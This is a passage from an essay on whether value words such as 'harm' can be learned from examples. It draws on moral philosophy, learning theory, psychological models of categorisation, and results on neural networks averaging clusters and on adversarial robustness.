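Väyrynen leaves the four steps alone and denies a premise on McDowell's side, that value words match no neutral description because they are evaluative. He thinks many other words match no neutral description either. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and it seems equally hard to say which experiences are painful without using the idea of pain. In biology, a body part may keep its role in development even when the genes or cells that normally produce it change, so a list of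 genes or cells need not match the biologist's category. We can explain why an outsider cannot extend "cruel" to new cases by supposing only that no description free of the word matches it, whether or not the word is evaluative.

If Väyrynen is right, a word can lack a neutral definition and still be learned from examples, because children learn "horse" and "red" that way. The lack of a definition could still make value words harder to learn than "horse" if the similarities among cruel acts are harder for a newcomer to notice than those among horses.

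### How much pattern does a learner need?

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, offers a way to test step 3. The calculation here follows an approach that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The harm table had six yes-or-no features and three clusters. Suppose a learner considers only rules of the form "combination 1, or combination 2, or combination 3", and the correct rule has this form. A combination specifies whether each feature must be present, must be absent or does not matter, so there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations and at most 729³, or about 387 million, rules.

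A rule counts as bad here if it gives the wrong answer in more than 5% of cases. The chance that a particular bad rule fits 450 random examples is less than 0.95⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10 billion. Even with 387 million rules to choose from, the chance that any bad rule fits all 450 examples is below 4%. A learner who picks any rule that fits them all can therefore be fairly confident that it will be right in at least 95% of new cases, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the examples.

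The calculation works even if no single feature is common to all harms, but only if the learner starts with a limited range of rules. A learner who treated every possible set of verdicts as equally likely would learn nothing about unseen cases. For every set that fitted the examples and included the verdict "harmful" for a new case, another would fit equally well and include the verdict "harmless".

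Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore right that learners need some pattern and that it can be disjunctive. But learners can find the pattern only if they consider the right kind of rule and can detect the relevant features. McDowell's outsider might fail by recording how much pain each act caused but never asking whether the person who acted cared about the victim. A shared form of life may lead other people to consider the right features and rules.

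### Clusters that never appear in the examples

A rule that is right in 95% of cases could still miss an entire cluster if that cluster makes up less than 5% of cases. To learn a union of clusters, a learner has to see examples of every cluster, which may take a long time if the examples are random.

Suppose a word covers ten equally common clusters. The first example comes from one of them, and the next has a 9/10 chance of coming from a different one, so it takes 10/9 more examples on average to reach the second cluster. It then takes an average of 10/8 examples to reach the third, and so on, up to 10 for the last. The average total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29 examples. After 29 examples, there is still a 41% chance that at least one cluster has not appeared, and it takes 51 examples to bring that chance below 5%.

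Rare clusters are a bigger problem. If a cluster makes up 1% of cases, 100 random examples will include none from it with probability of about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Cluster's share of cases | Chance that 100 random examples all miss it | Examples that give a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 2,995 |

If a word has ten clusters that each make up 1% of cases, then on average three or four of them will be missing from 100 examples. These figures generously assume that a learner needs only one example to learn a cluster. In practice, a neural network may fail to learn a cluster it has seen, or may blend it with others.

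A learner may still get an unseen cluster right if it resembles a familiar one. Someone who has seen only injuries might get somewhat better at recognising humiliation as a case of the word after seeing a person slapped in front of colleagues. A good teacher can help much more by choosing the examples. A parent who knew the ten clusters could cover them with ten examples, whereas a company that samples messages at random cannot rely on 29 to cover them all, or even on 299 if some clusters are rare enough.

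If Kirchin is right that the variations never end, no number of examples will cover them all. A learner could still use the word well most of the time if the unseen kinds of case are rare. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how rare they are, which he credited to Alan Turing. The share of future cases that will belong to unseen kinds is roughly the share of examples so far that are the only one of their kind. If 6 of 100 harmful examples are each the only one of their kind, about 6% of future harms will probably be of kinds that have not yet appeared. This estimate requires sorting the examples into kinds, so yes-or-no labels are not enough.

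Philosophers disagree about whether people do better than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's argument that a morally wise person can judge the full range of new situations reliably. They think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and affect one another in regular ways. Critics answer that the argument overestimates moral wisdom, which might fail in completely new circumstances. The calculation supports the critics on this point, since a learner can be reliable about familiar kinds of case without knowing the whole pattern.

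### A network trained on killing and letting die

Marcello Guarini (2013) tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. Guarini built the cases from six motives and eight consequences. The network received each case one phrase at a time and classified the act as permissible or impermissible. He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

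Guarini trained a network in two ways. One method gave it a verdict only at the end of each case. The other also gave it a verdict on each part along the way, so it learned to judge "Jill kills Jack" before it received Jill's motive. The second method was always faster, and it sometimes succeeded where training on complete cases failed.

The network developed its own arrangement of the cases as it learned to give verdicts, although its training data didn't specify which cases were alike. Each case was a point in a 24-dimensional space, with one dimension for each unit in the network's middle layer. Guarini compares this to how children learn to recognise similar cases, even though adults rarely explain in detail what is similar to what.

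One comparison came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion after rape is permissible too. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as forbidden. The network classified a case of killing to escape a burden as forbidden. Guarini argues that this case can still be closer to the permitted cases if the measure of distance accounts for how spread out each group is. This might explain how an analogy can lead someone to change a verdict.

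Guarini does not think the network supports Dancy. He interprets it as following contributory standards, under which killing always counts against an act, though how much it counts can vary and other considerations can outweigh it. Dancy, by contrast, thinks a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) raises similar doubts about whether such networks fit Dancy's view.

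The experiment is too small to settle what people do when they judge real cases, and it tests only part of what McDowell and his critics disagree about. Guarini chose the verdicts and the small stock of phrases used in all the cases. He tested the network on new combinations of familiar considerations. He did not test whether a network trained only on cases of killing and letting die could classify humiliation or a broken promise as right or wrong.

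### Natural abstractions

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have had much the same dispute. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world can be summarised in certain natural ways, and that many different learners will arrive at the same summaries. For example, you can usually predict how a tree will affect its surroundings from a few facts, such as its height and species, without knowing the position of every cell. If the hypothesis is true and human values are among these natural concepts, an AI system might learn roughly the right concept from enough data about people, without its designers having to define it.

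Wentworth argues that a concept can be precise even if its edge cases are not. "Tree" can be precise, for example, even though it is unclear whether it covers saplings, logs or petrified trunks. Suppose you have a long list of adults' heights with no record of anyone's sex. If each sex's heights follow a bell curve, enough data will let you estimate the average and spread of each group as accurately as you like, but you still could not tell whether a particular person of 170 cm was a man or a woman.

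This works for bell curves, but not for every kind of data. If points fill an L shape evenly, you can divide it into two rectangles in two different ways, and you can't find out which is right by collecting more points. Learning the word also requires a separate summary of each cluster, because the average of all harms would lie between injuries, humiliations and unfair losses, and might not describe any harm.

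Critics also reply that many important decisions concern edge cases. A court deciding whether an insult amounts to harassment gets little help from a precise description of typical harassment. They expect two networks with different training data to disagree often about edge cases, such as whether a sparkly plastic Christmas tree is a tree. An AI system that searches for actions with very high scores may also move far from the typical cases on which learners agree.

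Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, argues that extending human concepts to new cases requires human values. The history of "death" shows how this can happen. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so nobody needed to say which mattered most. Ventilators then made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Earlier uses of the word could not settle whether such a patient was dead, because they were consistent with either answer. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that these patients should count as dead. It mentioned the burden on families and hospitals, and the need for organs for transplant.

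Miles's claim is close to McDowell's, but an AI system might not need to share human values to extend a word as people would. It might only need to predict what people will decide, as a foreigner can learn which jokes will make the locals laugh without finding them funny. It would need information about people's concerns as well as about the cases. Language models have a good deal of this information because they learn from text in which people complain, apologise, tease and forgive one another, whereas McDowell's outsider has only a list of neutrally described acts.

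Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, is more doubtful. He argues that humans can learn properly from moral examples because they share a form of life, and that artificial agents are therefore unlikely to become fully competent moral judges. He allows that such agents may still be feasible in limited areas of public morality. The argument would be stronger with evidence that AI systems go wrong where it implies they should. A suitable test would compare a system's verdicts with people's on kinds of case that were missing from its training data and new to the people. If the system did as well as the people, a shared form of life would not be necessary for extending the word to new cases, though it might still be necessary for understanding why the word matters.

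Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2023) examine the opposite dependence in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They show mathematically that a machine that infers a person's values from their actions can get those values wrong if it is mistaken about the person's concepts. For example, if a tourist who has never heard of cycle lanes walks along one, a machine that assumes she knows what it is might conclude that she does not care about getting in cyclists' way. Rane and colleagues propose that the machine should infer concepts and values together, and they found in experiments that people do something similar when they interpret one another's actions. If Miles is also right, a machine cannot finish learning what "harm" covers before it learns how much people care about it, because it needs some knowledge of each to learn the other.

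## What do people acquire when a category has several clusters?

Someone who learns a word from examples might remember the examples themselves, a single average of them, or several averages, one for each cluster of similar examples. Psychologists have modeled each possibility to predict how a person will classify new cases. The predictions differ most when a category has several clusters, because an average across clusters may not resemble any member. In *SUSTAIN*, Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004) give the example of spoons, which tend to be either large and wooden or small and made of steel. The average of all spoons falls between the two types, so a person who knew only that average would know little about either.

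### Averages and remembered cases

A prototype learner stores one summary of each category, usually the average of its members, and assigns a new item to the category whose summary is nearest. An exemplar learner stores every case it has seen, along with its label. It compares a new item with all the stored cases, adds up the similarities for each category, and is more likely to choose the category with the larger total. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer introduced an influential exemplar model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky extended it into the generalised context model in the 1980s.

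Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, set out Nosofsky's model in three steps, here for two categories, A and B:

1. Find the distance d between the new item and a stored case. Take the difference between them on each feature, multiply it by the attention w that the learner pays to that feature, add up the results, and multiply the total by a sensitivity c. For a new item x and a stored case y, d = c × (w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …). The attention weights add up to 1.
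2. Convert the distance into a similarity, e^(−d). This is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
3. Add up the similarities to the stored members of A, and do the same for B. The probability of answering "A" is the total for A divided by the sum of both totals.

Suppose cases differ in only one feature, so each can be placed on a line. Members of a category lie at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and non-members lie at 4.5 and 5.5. The average of the members is 5. A learner who accepted everything within a certain distance of 5 could not accept any member without also accepting both non-members. Checking which group's average a case is closer to would not help, because the average of the non-members is also 5.

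An exemplar learner does much better. With c = 1, an item at 5 has a total similarity to the members of e^(−4) + e^(−3) + e^(−3) + e^(−4), or about 0.14. Its total similarity to the non-members is 2 × e^(−0.5), or about 1.21. The learner therefore answers "member" with probability 0.14 / (0.14 + 1.21), or about 0.10. For an item at 8, the totals are about 1.37 and 0.11, and the probability is about 0.92.

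But a learner can remember every case and still fail to separate the clusters. If c is only 0.1, distant cases count almost as much as near ones, and the probabilities become 0.60 at 5 and 0.67 at 8. The learner now accepts items in the gap more than half the time, mainly because it has stored twice as many members as non-members.

An exemplar learner can also separate the five cases in the harm table, which no system of points could do. Suppose the distance between two cases is the number of features on which they differ. The learner then assigns a probability of harm of at least 0.79 to each of the three harms and 0.22 to each of the two harmless cases. It also correctly assigns a low probability, 0.29, to the hotel that its owner sold at a loss and a wrecking crew then knocked down in front of a crowd, because this case is closest to the harmless demolition. A slap in front of colleagues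 gets 0.50 if its features are force, an exposed body and an audience, because it is as close to the demolition as it is to the punch. To get the slap right, the learner would have to give more weight to the exposed body than to the audience.

### Adding clusters when they are needed

A clustering learner stores several averages for a category if one is not enough. SUSTAIN, a model by Love and his colleagues, starts with one cluster at the first case. It assigns each later case to the nearest cluster and uses that cluster to predict the label. If the prediction is right, the cluster moves a little towards the new case, and if it is wrong, the model starts a new cluster there.

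Suppose this learner meets the six cases from left to right. It starts a cluster at 1 and correctly guesses that 2 is a member. It then wrongly guesses that 4.5 is a member, so it starts a second cluster there and uses it to classify 5.5 correctly. The cluster nearest to 8 is the one for non-members, so the learner guesses wrong again, starts a third cluster at 8 and uses it to classify 9 correctly. With practice, the clusters should settle near 1.5, 5 and 8.5. The table shows the results of applying the exemplar formula, with c = 1, to what each learner has stored.

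| Learner | Stored for members | Stored for non-members | Chance of "member" at 5 | Chance of "member" at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exemplar | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 4.5, 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Clustering | 1.5, 8.5 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

If the non-members are moved to 20 and 21, a single cluster for the members gives the right answer every time. The members still form two obvious groups, but SUSTAIN never splits the cluster because it does so only when grouping the members together causes mistakes. A child learning "harm" this way might need to meet harmless cases that combine features of different harms, such as friends teasing each other at a pool, before she separated injury from humiliation.

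The psychologist John Anderson's rational model, published around 1990, assigns each new case to a cluster by combining how well the case fits with how many cases the cluster already has. In one version, a cluster with M of the n cases so far has a starting probability of M / (n + α), and a new cluster has α / (n + α), so a larger α makes new clusters more likely. If α is 1 and there is one cluster of three cases and another of one, their starting probabilities are 3/5 and 1/5, which leaves 1/5 for a new cluster. The model then multiplies each probability by how likely the case's features would be in that cluster. A sufficiently unusual case can therefore start a new cluster whether or not the model predicted its label correctly.

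Love and colleagues think that the clusters people form also depend on what they are trying to do. In SUSTAIN, a learner who practises guessing an item's category can form different clusters from one who is told the category and practises guessing a missing feature, even if both see the same items. Anderson's model would give both learners the same clusters.

*Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (Griffiths, Canini and colleagues, 2007) shows that prototype and exemplar learning are two extremes of one statistical model. The hierarchical Dirichlet process gives each category its own collection of clusters. One setting, α, controls how readily a category gains new clusters, and another, γ, controls how often different categories share them. When γ is so large that categories share no clusters, the model becomes a prototype model as α approaches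 0, because all the members of a category go into one cluster. It becomes an exemplar model as α grows without limit, because every member gets its own cluster. Between these extremes, the model infers from the examples how many clusters each category needs. It starts with a bias toward few clusters, so a few unusual cases may not be enough to add one.

### Why some members seem more typical

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have the structure that Wittgenstein described. They chose 20 items from each of six categories and asked 400 students to list attributes, with a minute and a half per item. Each student saw one item from each category, so 20 students described each item. Rosch and Mervis then calculated each item's family resemblance score by adding up, for each of its attributes, the number of items in the category that had that attribute.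 For example, an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 items added 15 to the score of each item that had it.

Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Items with higher family resemblance scores tended to have better ratings, based on rank correlations (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly).

| Category | Correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical members |
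|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four of the categories had one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. Even a shared attribute could fail to distinguish its category, since "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread. Yet people who heard about the results felt sure that the members had a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, which do share many features. Wittgenstein's critic, who insisted that all games must have something in common, may have been thinking mainly of typical games.

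These results do not show whether people store averages or individual cases, because the family resemblance score adds up an item's overlap with every other member, much as an exemplar learner does. They also do not show that a category lacks a definition, since people give graded ratings even to odd numbers.

### Learning several clusters from examples

In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986) tested whether people expect a category to have a single centre. They showed students abstract "paintings" by an invented artist. The paintings contained three coloured rectangles, each of which could be any of ten sizes. For some students, each rectangle's size clustered around one typical value. For others, very small and very large sizes were common and medium sizes almost never appeared. Because each of the three rectangles had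 two common extremes, this second style had eight clusters. The students then judged whether each of 125 test paintings was by the same artist.

When the category had one centre, students learned its general shape from 20 examples. When it had eight clusters, students who had seen 20 examples accepted medium sizes more often than extreme ones, although they had seen hardly any medium sizes. Another group showed no clear preference after 150 examples. Flannagan and colleagues then showed eight more students 600 examples over four days, and by the end these students correctly favoured the extremes.

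The change was not always so gradual. Students in the four-day experiment already favoured the extremes after their first 150 examples, perhaps because people who had signed up for four days were more willing to concentrate. The early mistake could also have arisen because people remember sizes only roughly, so that their memories of small and large rectangles overlapped in the middle. But students found a category with several clusters easier to learn if they had just learned a similar one made from different pictures. This favours the view that they had expected a single centre and that the earlier task had weakened the expectation.

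The students saw only paintings by the target artist while learning, so nobody told them that a medium-sized example was wrong. With a few such corrections, they might have learned about the gap much sooner.

In one of Smith and Minda's experiments, students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups, and from the start they heard a whoop for each right answer and a buzz for each mistake. Six of the seven words in each group were the group's prototype or differed from it by one letter. The seventh was an exception that shared five letters with the other group's prototype. For example, if the prototypes were "gafuzi" and "wysero", "wysezo" belonged with "gafuzi". The students went through all 14 words 40 times.

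Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers at ten stages of training. They measured each model's error as the sum of the squared differences between its predictions and the student's answers for each word. Over the first three stages, the average error was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. Over the last three, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model. They concluded that people start with prototypes and later rely on remembered examples. For a different pair of groups without exceptions, the exemplar model also fit better late in training, but neither model had a clear advantage early on.

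Nosofsky and Safa Zaki objected in 2002, in *Exemplar and Prototype Models Revisited*, that this comparison had confused what people remember with how they turn it into an answer. The standard exemplar formula predicts that people will choose a category with 70% similarity 70% of the time, but a person might choose it nearly every time because it is more likely to be right. When Nosofsky and Zaki added a setting for how consistently people choose the more likely category, an exemplar model could also account for Smith and Minda's results. It predicted people's answers to new items better than prototype models did. The early advantage of the prototype model is therefore weak evidence that the students had stored averages.

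Griffiths and colleagues fitted a third model to the same data, one that infers the number of clusters. From the fourth stage on, it matched the students' answers at least as well as either of the other models. Around that stage, it switched from one cluster per group to two, one for the words near the prototype and one for the exception. On this account, the students could have learned the groups without relying on a single average or remembering every word separately.

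People also differ from one another. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) followed individual learners and found that many began by relying on a single feature and later judged by similarity to remembered examples. Smith and Minda had tested one-feature rules, which fitted their students' answers far worse than the prototype model did. The two studies' results may differ because of the materials, since one feature can stand out more in a drawing than one letter does in a nonsense word.

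### When people make their own groups

The experimenters chose the categories in all these experiments, but in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987), students formed their own. In the basic experiment, students received ten drawings of cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, markings and tail length. Two of the animals were opposite prototypes, and each of the other eight differed from one of the prototypes in a single feature. The students had to divide the animals into two equal groups in any way that seemed natural. They could have formed a group around each prototype, but every student sorted by one feature, such as the number of legs.

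Medin and his co-authors then tried to get people to sort by family resemblance. They added features, told students to use all of them, and replaced the animals with descriptions of people. The table shows some of the results.

| Materials and instructions | Sorted by family resemblance | Sorted by one feature | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with six features | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Animals with four features, told to use all of them | 0 | 32 | 0 |
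| People described by four unrelated traits | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| People described as mostly outgoing or mostly withdrawn, in varied words | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Animals with bird-like or other features, told that half could fly | 9 | 14 | 1 |

Students sorted by family resemblance much more often when an idea connected the features. Once they knew that half the animals could fly, for instance, they could see why a small body and feathers might go together. In another experiment, students sorted lists of symptoms that contained two equally regular pairings. Of 38 students, 21 used a pairing easy to explain, such as dizziness with earache, and only 7 used one harder to explain, such as a sore throat with a rash. Medin and his co-authors concluded that people build such categories from the connections they see between features as well as from the features themselves.

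Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, proposed that people first look for a defining feature and group items by it, then place the leftover items by similarity. A group that looks like a family resemblance category may therefore have started from one feature. When the 1987 experiments used features with three values, which made it hard to split the items by one feature, 12 of 59 students produced the family resemblance groups. Only one of the 12 described a method involving overall similarity.

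The results are better evidence about what people try first than about what they can eventually learn, because the students made their own groups instead of learning someone else's. A student who prefers to sort by legs can still learn a category that ignores legs if a teacher keeps correcting her. The instruction to make two equal groups may also have encouraged students to look for a feature that split the set in half.

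### Everyday categories

*Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) reviews several decades of research on everyday categories. In interviews about eight everyday category words, Hampton found that only half had features that every member needed. People could easily list relevant features but could not say which ones were necessary. Something similar happens with artificial categories. People readily learn to sort dot patterns by their similarity to a central pattern, but have great difficulty discovering a rule like "at least two of these three features".

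People also apply everyday words in ways that do not fit a list of conditions. They agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. Hampton explains that a car seat has enough of the features of chairs, and chairs have enough of the features of furniture, but the features that matter differ between the two comparisons. People also disagree with one another about borderline cases, and often change their own answers when asked again later.

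In one of Hampton's studies, half the people agreed that a mushroom was "either a fruit or a vegetable", although only 10% thought it was a vegetable and nobody thought it was a fruit. If people had checked the two categories separately, no more than 10% would have agreed. They seem to have combined the features of fruit and vegetables and asked whether a mushroom had enough of them. If people treat "injury, humiliation or unfair loss" in the same way, they might call something harmful because it has some features of each, even though it is not a case of any of them. A person can therefore know all the clusters and still judge some cases by their combined features.

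### From paintings and nonsense words to value words

Most of these experiments used artificial materials so that nobody would know the categories in advance, and the results may not apply directly to value words. The paintings, for example, varied in size, so there was a literal midpoint between the clusters. A punch and a withheld bonus have no such midpoint, so a learner may be less inclined to think of a typical harm as something between the two. The ratings of "lie" are closer to a direct test of a value word, but "lie" seems to have one central condition, so we can learn little from these ratings about words with several clusters.

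The order in which people learn is more likely to carry over to value words. The students began with something simple, such as one centre or one feature, and learned exceptions only after seeing them many times. Smith and Minda's students saw each exception 40 times. A child may see very few cases of a rare kind of harm, and months may pass between them.

A child usually gets more than yes-or-no labels. A whoop or a buzz tells a learner only whether the answer was right, and experiments that give only this feedback are closer to training a program than to bringing up a child. A parent can say, "You didn't hit him, but you made him look stupid in front of his friends." This points out the features that matter, much as a cluster label would. It may also supply the connection between features that Medin and his co-authors found important. One sentence about flying led many of their students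 to group the animals differently, so a child given a good explanation might need far fewer examples.

Unlike with nonsense words, a learner can also argue with the teacher about a value word. No student could have given a good reason why "wysezo" belonged with "wysero", because the experimenters had decided that it did not. A teenager who hears that a joke was harmless can reply that the person it was about stayed away from school the next day, and the adult may change his mind. Hampton distinguishes concepts that depend on facts about the physical world from those that depend on how a community uses a word, and he says a concept can move from one group to the other. Some value-laden concepts even acquire exact definitions. As a juror in London, Hampton had to apply one by deciding whether the accused possessed the goods, whether someone had stolen them, and whether the accused knew they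 were stolen. Part of learning a value word is learning which considerations can change a judgment, and experiments with a fixed answer key do not measure this.

People may also interpret a value word using a single feature they already know. When Medin and colleagues described the same traits in varied words, such as "careless" for one woman and "sloppy" for another, several students sorted the women by how likeable or good they seemed. A learner could similarly treat "harmful" as meaning "what people disapprove of". The learner would then classify most injuries, humiliations and unfair losses correctly without knowing the separate clusters. But they would misclassify harms that people around them accept, such as a humiliating initiation that everyone in a club thinks is fun, and harmless acts that those people condemn.

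Researchers could test these possibilities by teaching adults an invented value word that covers three clusters of social situations. Some learners would hear only "yes" or "no", and others would also hear a reason for each verdict. The test would include new cases from each cluster, blends that belong to none, and cases where the verdict conflicts with general approval or disapproval. If the learners who heard reasons needed fewer examples to learn the rarest cluster and accepted fewer blends, the reasons would have helped them learn the word better than verdicts alone.

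## What does a neural network acquire from yes-or-no labels?

A neural network trained on yes-or-no labels gets only verdicts, while people learning a value word usually hear some reasons too. Researchers have worked out mathematically what some simple networks learn from such labels, with two different results. In the theory of feature averaging, the network learns a blend of all the clusters, while in the multi-view theory, it learns some of the features that mark a class and never learns the others. Either kind of network can get every training example right, so a developer can't tell from the training results which one they have.

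### Feature averaging

Feature averaging concerns networks with one trained layer of neurons. Each neuron has one weight for each number in the input. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. This rule is known as a ReLU. The weights form an arrow in the same space as the inputs. The neuron responds strongly to inputs that point the same way as its arrow and not at all to inputs at right angles to it. The network adds up the outputs of its "yes" neurons, subtracts those of its "no" neurons, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive.

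Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied what such a network learns from data of the following kind:

1. There are k clusters in a space with d dimensions. Each cluster has a centre at distance √d from the origin, and the lines from the origin to any two centres are at right angles.
2. Some clusters count as "yes" and the rest as "no", in roughly equal numbers.
3. To produce a case, pick a cluster at random, start at its centre, and add random noise to each of the d coordinates.
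4. The network receives the case and its yes-or-no label, but nothing about its cluster.

The clusters are at right angles to each other, so they have no features in common. This would be a simplified model of "harm" if injuries, humiliations and unfair losses shared nothing.

Li and colleagues proved that the trained network classifies new cases almost perfectly. But every "yes" neuron points almost exactly towards the average of the "yes" centres, and every "no" neuron towards the average of the "no" centres, so no neuron specialises in one cluster. The proof assumes that d is much larger than k, that the weights start very small, and that training changes them in very small steps.

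The averaging comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the errors. Each "yes" example pulls every "yes" neuron that responds to it towards itself. Because the weights start out tiny, a single step makes all the "yes" neurons respond to all the "yes" examples, and from then on every "yes" cluster pulls on every "yes" neuron. The pulls stay about equally strong because the network's confidence is about the same for all the examples, so each neuron moves towards the average of the five cluster centres.

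*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already described a setting in which training produces a network that is easy to fool, although a much more robust one exists. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal suggested that averaging causes this and supported the idea with experiments. Li and colleagues then proved it for their own version of the problem.

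### How a small shift changes the answer

Suppose there are ten clusters with centres μ₁ to μ₁₀, and the first five count as "yes". Apart from an overall scale, the averaging network computes

score = ReLU((μ₁ + … + μ₅) · x) − ReLU((μ₆ + … + μ₁₀) · x),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. A centre multiplied by itself in this way gives d, and two different centres give 0. A case exactly at μ₁ therefore scores d − 0 = d, and the network answers "yes".

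Suppose the case is moved away from every "yes" centre and towards every "no" centre, by a fraction ε of each centre's length. The first term falls to d − 5εd and the second rises to 5εd, so the score is d(1 − 10ε). With k clusters split equally between "yes" and "no", the score is d(1 − kε), which reaches zero when ε = 1/k. The shift then consists of k pieces at right angles to one another, each of length (√d)/k. By Pythagoras, its total length is √k × (√d)/k = √(d/k).

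In their experiments, Li and colleagues used k = 10 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture. The shift is then about 17.5 units long, while the centres are √(2d), or about 78, units apart. The network can therefore misclassify a case after a shift less than a quarter as long as the distance between cluster centres.

An ordinary test would not reveal this. Random noise moves a typical case about 55 units from its centre, much further than 17.5, but only about one unit along the direction that changes the answer. Someone has to look for that direction, or a search for high scores has to find it.

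A network with one detector for each cluster could do much better by giving each case the label of the nearest centre. An error would then require moving a case about half the distance between two centres, or 39 units. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that no classifier can reliably withstand shifts of that length on such data, and that the nearest-centre rule comes close to this limit. With k clusters, the limit is √(k/2) times as long as the shift that defeats the averaging network, or about 2.2 times with ten clusters and 10 times with 200. Averaging therefore becomes more fragile as a word covers more clusters.

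For a value word, such a shift would correspond to many small changes made at once. Someone might rewrite a humiliating message to include traces of a greeting, a recipe, a sports report and several other kinds of harmless text. Each trace would have little effect alone, but an averaging network adds them up.

The network can also accept a case that belongs to no cluster. A case with 30% of the strength of each of the five "yes" centres scores 5 × 0.3 × d = 1.5d, which is more than a real member scores. Detectors that ignored anything below half strength would not respond to it. The learner that gave one point per feature of harm made the same kind of mistake when it scored the hotel demolition higher than the punch.

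### What cluster labels change

Li and colleagues proved a second theorem about the same data, for the case where every training example has a cluster label. The network has a separate group of neurons for each cluster and is trained to predict each example's cluster. To get a yes-or-no answer, they add up the probabilities of the "yes" clusters and subtract those of the "no" clusters. Each neuron now points towards the centre of its own cluster. The answer stays the same under input shifts of a length proportional to √d instead of √(d/k), so adding clusters does not make it more fragile in the same way.

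Cluster labels alone do not guarantee this. Li and colleagues describe a network that identifies every cluster correctly but is still easy to fool. Each of its detectors responds to its own cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. A case at μ₁ produces a response of 2d from its own detector and d from each of the other four "yes" detectors, so the network identifies the right cluster. But the sum shared by the detectors in a class makes the network vulnerable to the same kind of shift. Gradient descent avoids this solution in their setting, so the result depends on the training method as well as the labels.

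Both theorems were tested on artificial data with ten clusters and 1,000 training examples. With yes-or-no labels, each "yes" neuron pointed about equally towards all five "yes" centres. With cluster labels, each neuron pointed almost entirely towards the centre of its own cluster. The averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, but it depended on small starting weights and small training steps.

They also trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on two sets of pictures. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network had to sort the digits into odd and even. For CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of object, it had to separate aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer from dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to name the digit or object and converted its answers to the two classes. On both sets and on the artificial data, the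 network with ten labels stayed more accurate as they allowed larger shifts.

This is weaker evidence for averaging than the results on artificial data, because a network could become more robust just from getting more information about each picture. A useful control would divide the pictures into ten groups, each drawn from only one of the two classes but without regard to the kind of object. If learning these groups improved robustness just as much, separate clusters would not explain the improvement.

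Adversarial training, which adds shifted examples designed to fool the network, may make cluster labels unnecessary. On the artificial data, it partly separated the clusters and made the network almost as robust as cluster labels did.

In a 2024 paper, Min and Vidal changed the neurons instead, replacing the ReLU with a version that responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to the neuron's arrow. Suppose the arrow has a cosine of 0.8 with the centre of one cluster and 0.6 with the centre of another (the cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles). With ordinary neurons, both clusters pull equally hard, so the arrow turns towards the midpoint. With one setting of the new version, the pulls are proportional to the squares of the cosines, 0.64 and 0.36, so the arrow keeps turning towards the closer cluster.

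In 2025, Min and Vidal proved that yes-or-no labels are enough to make a network of such neurons almost optimally robust if the clusters are compact and the weights start out small. Real data fit the theory less well. When they trained the new neurons in 2024 to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, the network became more robust, but its neurons did not learn the individual digits.

### When an average cannot fit the labels

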